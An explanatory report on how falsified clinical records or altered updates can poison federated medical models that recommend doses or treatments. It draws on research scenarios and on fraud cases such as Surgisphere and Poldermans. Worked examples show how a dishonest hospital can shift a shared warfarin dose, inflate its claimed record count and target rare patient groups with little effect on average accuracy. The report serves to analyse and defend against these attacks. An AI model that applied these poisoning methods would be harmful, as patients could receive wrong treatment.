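# False health data in federated medical models and the risk of harmful treatment recommendations

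## How hospitals train a shared model and how it recommends treatment

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions that exchange model updates but keep their own data. It is useful to hospitals because a good medical model needs the records of many patients, and privacy rules and cost make it hard to combine records from separate health systems. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, treats medical records as a classic case of this problem. Federation can make a model more accurate because more patients contribute to it, but Boutros also lists operational complexity, privacy risks and unexpected imbalances in the model's accuracy among the trade-offs.

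The arrangement depends on trust, because no outsider sees the records behind a hospital's contribution. If the hospital, a supplier of its data or a patient has falsified some of those records, the false data can affect the shared model, which every participant uses, including hospitals whose own records are sound. Where the model helps to choose a drug or a dose, the false data could affect the treatment of a patient who has never been to the hospital it came from. A false record here means a clinical record that somebody deliberately fabricated or altered. This excludes honest errors such as a mistyped laboratory value, which can also do damage, but not in a direction anyone chose.

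### One round of training

Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They had in mind phones and tasks such as predicting the next word a user will type. Federated averaging remains the most widely used way of combining updates, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers. A hospital federation can run the same procedure with a few large participants instead of many small ones.

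The model itself is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine the output for any given input. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions come closer to the recorded outcomes. One round goes as follows:

1. The server, a computer that coordinates the federation, sends the current parameters to the hospitals. With phones it picks a random fraction of the devices each time; a handful of hospitals can all take part in every round.
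2. Each hospital starts from those parameters and trains on its own records. Its software takes a small batch of records, measures the prediction error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then takes the next batch, and may go through the whole set several times.
3. The hospital returns its update, which is the change in the parameters that this training produced. The records stay where they are.
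4. The server combines the updates by an aggregation rule, here a weighted mean, and the result is the shared model with which the next round begins.

The formula for the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ denotes the shared model's parameters after round $t$, and $K$ is the number of hospitals, indexed by $k$. Hospital $k$ starts from the shared parameters $w_t$ and trains on its own records to get $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records across all hospitals, so its share is $n_k/n$. The server multiplies each hospital's parameters by that hospital's share and adds up the results. Because the shares add up to one, this gives the same result as adding the weighted average of the hospitals' changes, $w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, to $w_t$.

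Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter starts at 0.50 and the hospitals' values after training are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the new shared value is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.55. The largest hospital raises the parameter by 0.06 and the smallest lowers it by 0.01.

This formula explains much of the effect of false data. A hospital's influence grows with its number of records, but the server cannot see the records to count them. The server also averages in every update without checking whether it is accurate. McMahan and colleagues designed the procedure to reduce communication, and they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the usual method of the time. The procedure also worked well in their tests on unevenly distributed data, but they explicitly left participants that send corrupted updates outside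 the scope of their work.

The hospitals' models need a shared starting point. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the combined model performed poorly. The average did better on the full data than either model alone when both had started from the same parameters. The server therefore sends every hospital the same model at the start of each round, so a distortion from one round is part of every hospital's starting point in the next.

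Privacy measures make a distortion harder to trace. McMahan and colleagues recommended that the server keep updates only briefly, and noted that participants could send them without identifying information, because averaging does not depend on who sent which update. Some federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the combined update to the server but not any single participant's.

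### Three kinds of model behind a recommendation

Some models predict a drug dose from a patient's characteristics. For example, a model might use a patient's age, weight and genetic make-up to predict their weekly dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Such a model learns from patients for whom doctors have already found a suitable dose, so a falsified dose in their records gives the model a false example of what it should predict.

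Other models estimate a treatment effect, the difference in outcome between giving and withholding a treatment. An oncologist might want to know whether a targeted drug would add to the survival of patients with a particular brain tumour, compared with standard care. Makhija, Kim and Ghosh (2024), in *Leveraging Data from Disparate Sources for ITE Estimation in Federated Learning Settings*, built a federated model of this kind and defined the effect for a type of patient as

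$$\tau_j(x) = \mu_j(x) - \mu_0(x)$$

where $x$ is the patient's characteristics, $\mu_j(x)$ is the average outcome of patients with those characteristics under treatment $j$, and $\mu_0(x)$ is their average outcome without it (or under a placebo or standard care). If 70% of such patients would survive two years with the drug and 60% without, the effect is 10 percentage points.

Each patient receives one treatment, so nobody observes what would have happened under the other. The model has to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients. This is valid only if one patient's treatment doesn't change another's outcome, the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the result, and every type of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. The probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives treatment $j$ is called the propensity, which Makhija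 and colleagues write as $\pi(x,j)$. A falsifier can therefore change the estimate by misreporting who received the drug or how ill they were beforehand, as well as by misreporting outcomes.

The last kind of model learns a policy, a rule that uses a patient's current state to choose the next treatment decision and is designed to achieve the best result over the whole course of treatment. In intensive care, such a policy might adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs every few hours for a patient with sepsis.

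The closest federated work is simpler than the sepsis policy, which would make a chain of choices for the same patient. Konti, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2026) treated the choice of treatment at each hospital as a multi-armed bandit, a problem of picking repeatedly among options of unknown value and learning from each result. An ordinary bandit problem involves one choice per patient. Their method uses upper confidence bounds, which are optimistic estimates. A treatment scores well if its results have been good, or if so few patients have received it that it might still prove good. A lead hospital passes these bounds between hospitals with similar patients, and an adjusted version between hospitals whose patients differ. The researchers tested the method in a simulated clinical trial that used real COVID-19 data, according to Duke University's *A Federated Learning Framework for Ethical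 Dynamic Treatment Allocation Across Heterogeneous Hospitals*. Whether there is one choice per patient or a chain of them, what the algorithm learns early on affects which treatments later patients get, so false early results could shape the evidence collected afterwards.

Many medical models do not compare treatments. A model that predicts how a patient will respond to chemotherapy estimates $\mu_j(x)$ for that treatment alone, so it cannot show whether an alternative would work better. A model that predicts complications does not evaluate treatments at all. Either can still influence care when a clinician or a fixed threshold turns its prediction into a decision.

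"Personalised" has two meanings in this literature. A personalised recommendation is fitted to the patient, so the dose or estimated effect depends on $x$, whereas personalised federated learning fits a model to each hospital. A single warfarin model common to all hospitals could therefore give highly personal doses without personalised federated learning. In the design by Makhija and colleagues, the hospitals jointly train the parts of the model that represent patients and treatments and relate the two, but each hospital has its own final predictor, partly because hospitals may measure different outcomes. This gives some separation, since another hospital's false records are not used directly to train the local predictor, but they can still affect it through the shared parts.

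### Kinds of attack

Data poisoning means putting false records into training data to change what a model learns. The hospital's software may still work as designed, correctly computing an update from the false records. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, regardless of the training data. This gives the attacker more freedom, because the altered update need not be one that any set of records would produce, but it requires control over the training software or over what the hospital sends. Someone who can only add entries to a patient's chart is limited to data poisoning.

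Attacks also differ in aim. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse for patients in general, for instance by increasing a dosing model's errors for all kinds of patients. If the attack is strong enough to matter, it will tend to cause a noticeable drop in the model's average accuracy. A targeted attack is designed to cause a chosen error, such as doses that are too high for patients with poor kidney function, without changing the rest of the model's performance. Average accuracy may not reveal this kind of attack if few patients are affected.

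A backdoor is an error that a model learns to make only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In an image model, the trigger could be a small mark in the corner of a scan, and the model would behave normally on scans without the mark. An attacker can try to plant the error through false records or an altered update, and it is called a backdoor in either case.

Attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between hospitals. A children's hospital and a cancer centre will send different updates even when both are honest, because their patients, equipment, coding and practice differ. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that these differences, known as heterogeneity, increase the danger of poisoning because an attacker can exploit skewed local updates to manipulate the shared model. They add that heterogeneity also weakens conventional defences.

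### How far real use has gone

The Cancer AI Alliance is an American network that links Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins. It formed in October 2024 and launched its federated platform on 1 October 2025, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. Dana-Farber's launch announcement described eight research projects and de-identified data on more than one million patients, and said the aims included predicting treatment response. The Alliance has $40 million in funding and seven technology partners, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*.

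After the launch, Fred Hutch described the projects as road tests of the platform. One of them follows the training round almost exactly. Clemens Grassberger, a mathematical modeller of cancer, is building a model to identify patients whose bone metastases (tumours that have spread to bone) need early radiation, before they cause fractures or press on the spinal cord. Up to half of patients with metastatic cancer develop these tumours, too many to irradiate them all. He planned to settle the model's structure on Fred Hutch data and then send it to the other centres. Each would train it on about 70% of its own records, return the parameters for merging, and then test the updated model on the other 30%. This test helps guard against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it is weaker against falsification, because a centre with false records throughout its data would be testing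 the model partly against them. The platform also blocks any query that covers fewer than five patients, TechTarget reports. This protects privacy but would also keep an analyst elsewhere from looking closely at a handful of suspicious records.

The US National Cancer Institute runs the other network. After a first pilot with centres in Oregon and Philadelphia, it tested connections with three more centres in 2025, according to its *Federated Learning* page. In 2026 it is funding four centres to adapt MedGemma, a medical AI model, to better match cancer patients to clinical trials. The centres exchange only adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a large model. The network's leader, Topaloglu, writes in *Questions Answered* that it is still a pilot with eight participating groups and that the goal is to connect 74 cancer centres.

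Some of the projects come closer to recommending treatment than others. The table includes two from Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025).

| Project | What the researchers want from it | Bearing on treatment | Latest reported stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance: IDH-mutant glioma, a rare brain cancer | Which patients are most likely to benefit from targeted drugs | Close to a treatment effect | Launched as research, November 2025 | Johns Hopkins Medicine |
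| Alliance: bone metastases | Which patients face the highest risk of skeletal problems | Risk prediction to select patients for radiation | In development | Fred Hutch |
| Alliance: language model trained on health records | Later diagnoses, treatments or test results | Forecasts what will happen, without comparing options | In training, November 2025 | Johns Hopkins Medicine |
| Alliance: lung cancer analysis with an AI tool | Answers to research questions, such as survival under two drugs | Compares treatments for researchers | Under validation | Fred Hutch |
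| National Cancer Institute: breast cancer | A person's risk, from mammograms and genetic variants | None directly | Planned as the network's first model | National Cancer Institute |
| National Cancer Institute: chemotherapy | A patient's response | Outcome under one treatment | Proposed | National Cancer Institute |

The glioma project comes closest to a personalised recommendation, and it is a study of practice and outcomes at the participating centres. At the National Cancer Institute, work on treatment response has moved somewhat beyond a proposal. The institute's *Federated Foundational Models* (2026), a notice for a research meeting in April, lists it beside trial matching as a task for the adapted MedGemma. News from the second half of 2026 adds little. The institute's *Federated Learning Across NCI Cancer Centers with FLAIMME* (2026), a notice for a talk on 16 September, mentions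 six uses in oncology and again singles out trial matching. The talk will cover lessons on deployment timelines and failure modes, but the notice reports no model in clinical use.

Federated learning research has some contact with routine care. In *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Learning for Biomedical Applications with Large-Scale Distributed Data*, a research group reports that it deployed a model for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays in health systems at three sites. A doctor still chooses the treatment. None of these accounts describes a federated model that recommends treatment at the bedside, though a hospital or company could be using one without having announced it. In the two cancer networks, as their members describe them, a false record could at present distort a research finding, but it could change a patient's dose only if someone first put one of these models into clinical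 use.

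## Who could supply false clinical data and how it enters the record

A clinical record combines entries from many sources. The patient describes symptoms and past illnesses, a clinician records a diagnosis and orders a treatment, and laboratory machines and monitors add readings. A coder then assigns the standard codes the hospital uses for billing, and someone may add the outcome months later. The training software treats all these entries as true. Anyone who supplies an entry can put false information into the training data, but only in the fields they contribute to, and most entries are checked in some way.

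| Source of false data | Fields within reach | Checks that a false entry would meet |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or data company acting as a body | Every field, and the update itself | Audits by insurers and regulators; comparison with other institutions |
| An insider with routine access | Whatever the job covers, such as scans, codes or trial outcomes | Colleagues who know the patient; access logs; comparison with the original chart |
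| An outsider who has broken into a hospital's systems | The fields open to the stolen account, and possibly the training software | Security monitoring; backups; contradictions with other systems |
| A single patient | Medical history, symptoms, drugs taken at home, readings from home sensors | Examination, blood tests, pharmacy records |
| Many patients acting together | The same fields, repeated across clinics | The same checks at each visit; a search for patterns across patients |

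False or unverifiable clinical data has already affected treatment, in some cases for years. In the cases below, it did so through journals, guidelines and regulators, and none was an attack on a federated model. They are still the best available evidence on who had the access to supply such data and how long others took to notice.

### A hospital or company acting as a body

An institution has the most ways to corrupt a model because it keeps the records and runs the training software. It could falsify any field, or ignore its records and alter its model update directly. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, analysed how such attacks might work in medicine. The motives they consider include undermining a rival health system, reducing an insurer's payouts and steering prescriptions towards a drug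 company's products.

A more ordinary motive, unrelated to the model, is money. Where insurers pay more for sicker patients, a hospital gains by coding a more serious diagnosis than the chart supports. Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 50 of them survive. If the hospital also codes 50 mildly ill patients as severe, and 45 of those survive, the apparent survival rate in severe illness rises from 50% to 63%. A model trained on these codes would overestimate survival in severe illness, and it might attribute the higher survival to whatever drug the hospital prefers. An auditor can catch this by comparing the codes with the charts, but coding rules leave room for judgement, so it isn't always clear whether a generous code is false.

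The best-known recent case of doubtful institutional data involves Surgisphere, a little-known health data company. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying against COVID-19. The study used Surgisphere's database and purportedly covered 96,000 hospitalised patients on six continents, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Major Study That Raised Concerns About Hydroxychloroquine Has Been Retracted*. It reported a 34% higher risk of death and a 137% higher risk of serious heart arrhythmias among patients on the drug, according to the World Economic Forum's *Africa 'least affected' by COVID-19; hydroxycholoroquine trial suspended* (2020).

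Within days, the paper led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial and France to roll back its recommendations for wider use of the drug in severe cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Paper*. More than 180 scientists signed a letter pointing out apparent inconsistencies and asking for the full data. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements, according to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*. Offord reported in *Lancet, NEJM Retract Surgisphere Studies on COVID-19 Patients* that the three authors from outside the company then asked *The Lancet* to retract the paper because they could no longer vouch for its sources. The journal did so on 4 June, 13 days after publication,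 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere study just over an hour later.

The World Health Organization had announced on 3 June that its trial would resume, according to the World Economic Forum's *WHO ‘especially worried’ over Central and South America; hydroxycholoroquine trial resumes* (2020). Other trials took longer to resume. MORU (2020), a tropical medicine research unit, complained that its trial still lacked permission to restart. That trial was testing whether lower doses could prevent COVID-19, a question the *Lancet* paper had not addressed.

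The retractions established that outsiders could not verify the data, but did not prove that somebody had invented it. As far as anyone can tell, the paper did not keep an effective treatment from hospital patients. *When I Use a Word . . . Retraction* (Aronson, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which 25.7% of hospital patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, against 23.5% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest damage was to the trials that could have settled such questions.

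Surgisphere also posted a report on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Latin American governments cited the report when they recommended the drug for COVID-19. Peru added ivermectin to its treatment guidelines on 8 May 2020 and withdrew the recommendation in October, according to Offord in *Surgisphere Sows Confusion About Another Unproven COVID-19 Drug*. In Bolivia, the authorities distributed 350,000 doses in one city, according to ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona. Along with the report, ISGlobal names laboratory results and local doctors' experience with the drug as reasons for the guidelines.

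As in a federation, people relied on Surgisphere's pooled results without being able to see the records, and the holder cited confidentiality as the reason. But the members of a medical federation are usually known hospitals with real patients, so it would be hard for one of them to invent its whole database and easier to falsify part of it.

### An insider with routine access

An insider needs no special technical access to falsify training data. Abtahi and colleagues name radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could alter it during their normal work. They suggest motives including sabotage, hostility to a group of patients and personal gain. A researcher who wants a publishable result, or a coordinator who needs to fill a trial with eligible patients, may also falsify data without knowing that a model will later learn from it.

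The case that may have affected patients most involves beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors hoped that a short course around an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a team led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans published the first DECREASE trial, which it had stopped early after reporting an overwhelming survival benefit. American health bodies then adopted the practice as a safety recommendation and a measure of hospital quality, according to *Quantity Over Quality*, a review of such measures. The European Society of Cardiology recommended it from 2009 for certain heart patients having high-risk surgery.

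Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. Its inquiry found that he had used fictitious data in one study and that two conference reports contained data known to be unreliable, according to MDedge's *Shattered Trust Mars Don Poldermans' Research*. Erasmus said at the time that he accepted the findings but called his actions unintentional. Dutch newspapers said a further inquiry, which reported in 2012, had found papers based on made-up patient details and one study that included three patients who had not had operations at the hospital, according to DutchNews' *Erasmus medical professor research fraud was wider* (2012). Poldermans denied faking data. He blamed gaps in the records on water damage and on files the university had thrown away, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012).

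According to a reader's summary of the 2012 findings, posted below that article, investigators compared the patient's electronic chart, the form staff filled in for the study, the study database and the published paper. In three of the trials, these disagreed on essential points. The comparison is a powerful way to catch an insider because a falsifier has to keep all four consistent, but it requires access to the charts. In a federation, the hospital under suspicion may be the only one with that access.

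*Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) reports that the European recommendation stayed at the strongest level until 31 July 2014, more than two and a half years after the scandal, and that its main support came from two of the discredited trials. Cole and Francis had pooled the remaining credible trials in 2013 and found that starting beta-blockers before surgery increased deaths by 27% (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). The drugs reduced non-fatal heart attacks but increased strokes and low blood pressure.

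How many people died as a result is much less certain. Britain performs about 2.5 million procedures a year for which the guidelines recommended the drugs, and from this the researchers calculated that as many as 10,000 deaths might result, according to a blog post by NEJM (2013). Francis cautioned even then that nobody could reliably work out the true figure. In January 2014 he and Cole published a far larger estimate of 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. Below Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014), a comment in the researchers' name set out the arithmetic:

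$$40{,}000{,}000 \times 0.019 \times \frac{0.27}{1.27} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

The first number is the annual count of operations in Europe, and the second is the share of surgical patients who die. The fraction is the proportion of those deaths the drug would have caused, since a 27% increase means 0.27 of every 1.27 deaths are extra.

This is an upper-end calculation at best. It treats all 40 million patients as if they had taken the drug and faced the same proportional increase in risk as the trial patients. Another reader pointed out that if a fifth of operations were major and half of those patients were at high risk, the figure would fall tenfold. The uncertainty in the trials matters just as much, because the same formula gives about 7,500 deaths a year if the increase in deaths is 1% instead of 27%.

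The *European Heart Journal* removed the article within 48 hours. Its editor said a colleague had published scientific claims without the necessary peer review. Cole and Francis replied that they had only multiplied published numbers and had acknowledged that other estimates were possible. An editorial in the journal then disputed the medical claim, as summarised in Medical Xpress' *Beta blockers and perioperative care* (2014). The editors objected that one large trial, POISE, dominated the pooled result and had used very high doses immediately before surgery, which the European guidelines did not recommend. They also said the validity of the original 1999 trial remained uncertain, because the journals had so far retracted only one of Poldermans's papers.

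Later evidence has not fully settled the matter. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a 2020 review of earlier meta-analyses, found higher mortality after non-cardiac surgery in the analyses with a low risk of bias. It estimated that the drugs prevent one heart attack for every 72 patients treated and cause one death for every 214. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found fewer deaths among treated patients, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trials varied widely. The better-conducted trials suggest that the recommendation probably did harm, but they do not support any particular death toll. Erasmus's 2011 assurance that there were no medical implications for patients covered only study participants, not the far larger number of patients treated under the guidelines.

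Doubtful trial data also helped sustain the case for ivermectin. After one group's pooled analysis of ivermectin trials drew an expression of concern, the researchers said they would retract it and publish a new one. The new analysis found that the drug's apparent effect on survival depended on "largely poor quality and potentially fraudulent studies", according to MedicalBrief. A meta-analysis of this kind is a weighted average of trial results, so, as in federated averaging, a few false contributions with large effects can outweigh many genuine ones with small effects.

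### An outsider who breaks in

An outsider who steals an employee's login can change whatever that employee can change. The motive could be extortion, sabotage or the interests of a foreign state, and the intruder need not care about the hospital's reputation. Changes to individual charts may still contradict the laboratory's own system or a backup. But an intruder who reaches the computer that trains the model can interfere with training without changing any charts, so even a perfect audit of the records would not detect the attack.

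Abtahi and colleagues constructed a scenario in which 20 to 50 institutions train a shared model to classify pathology samples, and an attacker takes control of one institution's part of the system. The attacker sends altered updates, and the shared model begins to misclassify rare cancers at every participating hospital. The researchers assume that the attack gets past aggregation rules designed to resist dishonest participants. They expect the source to be very hard to identify, partly because privacy protections limit what anyone can inspect.

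They give this scenario medium confidence, which they define as support from analogous studies in related fields. That seems about right, because other researchers have demonstrated attacks on federated models in the laboratory, but nobody has reported this one in a working pathology network. The choice of rare cancers is a detail of the scenario, not a research finding. In the table of scenarios, the estimated time to detection is more than a year.

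The same paper describes an attack on the company that supplies a pretrained medical model, also with medium confidence. The attacker would plant an error in the model before the hospitals received it, and the error might survive their later training. A federation that adapts an existing model could therefore start from a compromised one even if all its participants are honest.

### Patients, alone and together

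Patients may give a false history for many reasons, including shame about how much they drink, fear of losing insurance or a driving licence, or a wish to obtain a drug or a place in a trial. Few intend to mislead a model. They can misstate their symptoms, habits and past illnesses, and can claim to have taken drugs that they did not take. They can also produce a false reading from a home device, for instance by letting someone else wear it. They usually cannot change a laboratory value or the hospital's record of what it prescribed.

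Testing a patient does not always correct a false report. Suppose a patient on warfarin skips doses but tells the doctor otherwise. The blood test correctly shows too little effect, so the doctor raises the prescribed dose. The chart now contains an accurate test result and an accurate prescription, but together they wrongly imply that a person of this age, weight and genetic make-up needs the higher dose, and a dosing model would learn from that example.

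One such patient among 10,000 has very little influence. Misreporting is a bigger problem when many people do it in the same direction, because their errors do not cancel out. If heavy drinkers often describe themselves as light drinkers, the model will overestimate the risk of liver disease for people who really do drink little. Shared embarrassment can cause this without any coordination, and a larger federation would not correct it if patients everywhere misreport in the same way.

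In the other scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker recruits several hundred people to book genuine appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months and give false histories. An AI scribe, software that writes up consultations, enters these histories in their records, so nobody has to break into the system. The health system later trains its clinical models on those records. The researchers argue that each visit would look legitimate, and that privacy and anti-discrimination rules would discourage the hospital from searching for patterns across patients.

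They give this scenario low confidence, meaning that they extrapolated it with significant uncertainty, and they describe it as unprecedented. Their cost estimate is also rough. The text gives $20,000 to $200,000 for recruiting the participants, while the table starts at $50,000, and neither figure appears to cover the visits themselves. Hundreds of people would also have to keep the secret for more than a year, and examinations and test results would contradict many of their stories. A model that learns from confirmed diagnoses or measured outcomes would be harder to mislead than one that learns mainly from the notes. The scenario concerns a single health system, so its effect on a federation would also depend on that system's weight in it.

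The paper's estimates of detection time need similar caution. The general range is 6 to 12 months, but it is more than a year for the pathology scenario and more than a year or never for the fake visits. Abtahi and colleagues state that they based these times on expert judgement informed by laboratory studies, and that their scenarios are neither documented incidents nor validated clinical studies. Their claim that a small number of false records is enough for an attack has firmer support because it comes from laboratory experiments, though not from tests on working hospital systems. The published version adds useful confidence ratings, which were missing from the scenario table in their earlier preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025).

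The time taken to act on suspect data has varied widely in published research. Surgisphere's *Lancet* paper was retracted after 13 days because it was prominent and many specialists read it at once. Erasmus dismissed Poldermans 12 years after the first DECREASE paper. These cases don't involve models, but a shared model might be closer to the slower case because its users see only the recommendations and have no published table of patients to examine.

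Abtahi and colleagues do not report a confirmed poisoning of a clinical model. In an interview published by his university, Karolinska Institutet (*AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, 2026), Abtahi said he was not suggesting that such attacks were happening. The paper nevertheless ends with the prediction that data poisoning in clinical AI will eventually happen, while its evidence supports the weaker claim that an attack is possible. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because attackers would try to avoid detection and hospitals may have little incentive to publicise an attack.

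### Honest causes of the same distortion

Missing records and false records can make a drug look better by the same amount, so a model cannot detect falsification from the numbers alone. Suppose 100 patients receive a drug and 60 survive. If the hospital loses track of 10 of the patients who died, its records show 60 survivors among 90 patients, or 67%. If someone instead falsely records seven of the deaths as survivals, the records show 67 survivors among 100 patients, also 67%.

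Honest mistakes can be just as systematic. A laboratory machine that reads slightly high will raise the results of every patient it tests, and a coding template with the wrong default can repeat the same wrong diagnosis thousands of times. Random typing errors distort an average less, since some are too high and others too low, but they still make a model less precise.

Biased practice is a different problem, because the record may accurately describe what happened. Abtahi and colleagues mention a formula for kidney function that adjusted the result by race. It delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. A model trained on those decisions could learn to repeat the delay even if all its data were accurate. Existing bias might also hide an attack on one group of patients. If the group already receives worse care, a hospital may mistake the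 new errors for a familiar inequality.

The cause matters once somebody investigates. An honest hospital has good reason to cooperate and can recalibrate the machine, trace the missing patients or correct the codes. A falsifier may respond with more false records and adjust later ones to pass whatever check exposed the first. Carelessness and invention can be hard to tell apart in practice. Poldermans cited water damage and discarded files, but the loss of the original documents also removes the evidence needed to decide between the two.

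## How one hospital's false records shift the shared model

How far false records move the shared model depends partly on how wrong they are and partly on how much weight their hospital's update gets, which varies with the method of combining updates. A one-parameter model illustrates most of this.

### Ten hospitals and one average dose

Suppose ten hospitals, each with 1,000 records, want to estimate the average weekly dose of warfarin their patients need. Nine are honest and report 27, 28, 29, 29, 30, 30, 31, 32 and 34 mg, with a mean of 30 mg. These estimates differ because the hospitals' patients differ in age, weight and diet. The tenth hospital has falsified its records and reports 60 mg, which raises the weighted mean to 33 mg, a 10% increase for patients at all ten hospitals.

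The size of the shift is

$$\text{shift} = s\,(v - m)$$

where $s$ is the dishonest hospital's share of all the records, $v$ is the value it reports and $m$ is the honest mean. Here that gives 0.1 × (60 − 30) = 3 mg. The hospital can also increase its share, because the server has only the hospital's word for how many records it holds. If the tenth hospital claims 4,000 records, its share rises from 10% to 4,000 out of 13,000, or 31%, and the estimate rises to 39.2 mg. It has not had to invent any more patients, only a larger number to send with its update.

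A report of 60 mg would stand out because the highest honest value is 34 mg. If the tenth hospital reported 34 mg instead, it would match the highest honest value, but the mean would rise to only 30.4 mg. A falsifier with a tenth of the records therefore has to choose between shifting the mean substantially and avoiding notice. This tradeoff is less severe when honest hospitals differ more from one another. If their estimates had the same mean but ranged up to 38 mg, a report of 38 mg would not look unusual and would raise the mean by 0.8 mg, twice as much as before.

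Training normally runs for many rounds. In each round, the honest hospitals' records pull the estimate towards 30 mg and the tenth hospital's records pull it towards 60 mg. In this simple model the pulls balance at 33 mg, so more rounds leave the error unchanged. If the tenth hospital left the federation, further training on the other nine would bring the estimate back to 30 mg. A neural network has millions of interacting parameters, so its recovery would be harder to predict.

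### Why rare groups are more exposed

The tenth hospital has much more influence over a small group of patients. Suppose carriers of a rare genetic variant need only 20 mg a week, and each honest hospital has 20 carriers among its 1,000 patients. The tenth hospital's 1,000 records include 180 false carriers, each with a recorded dose of 40 mg, and its other records are accurate.

The false carriers make up 1.8% of the federation's records but half of its carriers. A model fitted to all the records jointly would recommend 30 mg for carriers, the average of 180 true doses of 20 mg and 180 false doses of 40 mg. That is 50% more than they need.

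The result is different if each hospital fits its own model and the server averages the ten results by total number of records. Each honest hospital then estimates 20 mg for carriers and the tenth estimates 40, so the shared value is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 40 = 22 \text{ mg}$$

Neither joint fitting nor averaging separate fits is safer in every case. Joint fitting gives each carrier equal weight, so the tenth hospital has half the influence over the carriers' dose. Averaging the separate fits by total records gives it a tenth of the influence, however many carriers it lists. Averaging limits the damage here, but it would do more harm than joint fitting if the hospital had listed only one carrier, a false one. Averaging would still give 22 mg, whereas joint fitting would give 20.1 mg because the false carrier would be one among 181.

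Federated averaging falls between the two, depending on how much each hospital trains before it sends an update. Take a simple model with one parameter, $c$, for the carriers' dose, and suppose that training reduces the squared error. The value on which the rounds settle is

$$c = \frac{\sum_k s_k (1 - a_k)\, y_k}{\sum_k s_k (1 - a_k)}, \qquad a_k = (1 - \eta p_k)^E$$

Here $s_k$ is hospital $k$'s share of all records, $y_k$ is the carriers' dose in its records, and $p_k$ is the fraction of its patients who are carriers. The hospital takes $E$ training steps per round, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. These steps leave a fraction $a_k$ of the original gap between the shared value and the hospital's own value.

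Carriers make up 18% of the tenth hospital's records and 2% of each honest hospital's, so at first its steps close the gap between the model and its own answer nine times as fast as an honest hospital's steps do. With one step per round, this is enough to balance all nine honest hospitals, and the resulting dose is 30 mg. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the dose is 29.6 mg for 10 steps per round, 26.8 mg for 100 and 22.3 mg for 1,000, because with more steps the honest hospitals also have time to get close to their own answer before the server averages. An engineer who changes the number of local steps to reduce communication would therefore also change how much this attack shifts the dose, perhaps without realising it.

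The error in carriers' doses would barely change the model's average error, the usual measure of its quality. Carriers make up 180 of the 9,000 patients at the honest hospitals, so an extra 10 mg for each of them adds at most 0.2 mg to the average. The tenth hospital's large number of carriers doesn't prove fraud either, since a referral centre for patients with unusual drug responses might honestly report the same number.

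A real dosing model would probably not have a parameter that affects only carriers. Its predictions for carriers would also depend on what it learned from other patients about age, weight and other drugs. That could dilute the effect of the false records, or it could spread part of the error to patients who resemble carriers in other ways.

### What an altered update adds

Someone who can change only the records is limited to plausible values. Suppose the software rejects any weekly dose above 100 mg. The tenth hospital, with 1,000 records, can then raise the shared mean to at most 37 mg, by reporting 100 mg for every patient.

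Someone who controls the update can skip the records and send whatever number produces the desired result. To bring the shared mean to 60 mg, the tenth hospital must send 330 mg, because (270 + 330)/10 = 60. Anyone would recognise 330 mg as absurd, but a single parameter in a neural network has no clinical meaning, so nobody could spot an absurd value by medical knowledge alone. The server would have to compare the update with those from other hospitals.

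An attacker that controls its own updates can also examine the shared model after every round and adjust its next update. False records, by contrast, are usually in place before training starts and stay the same throughout.

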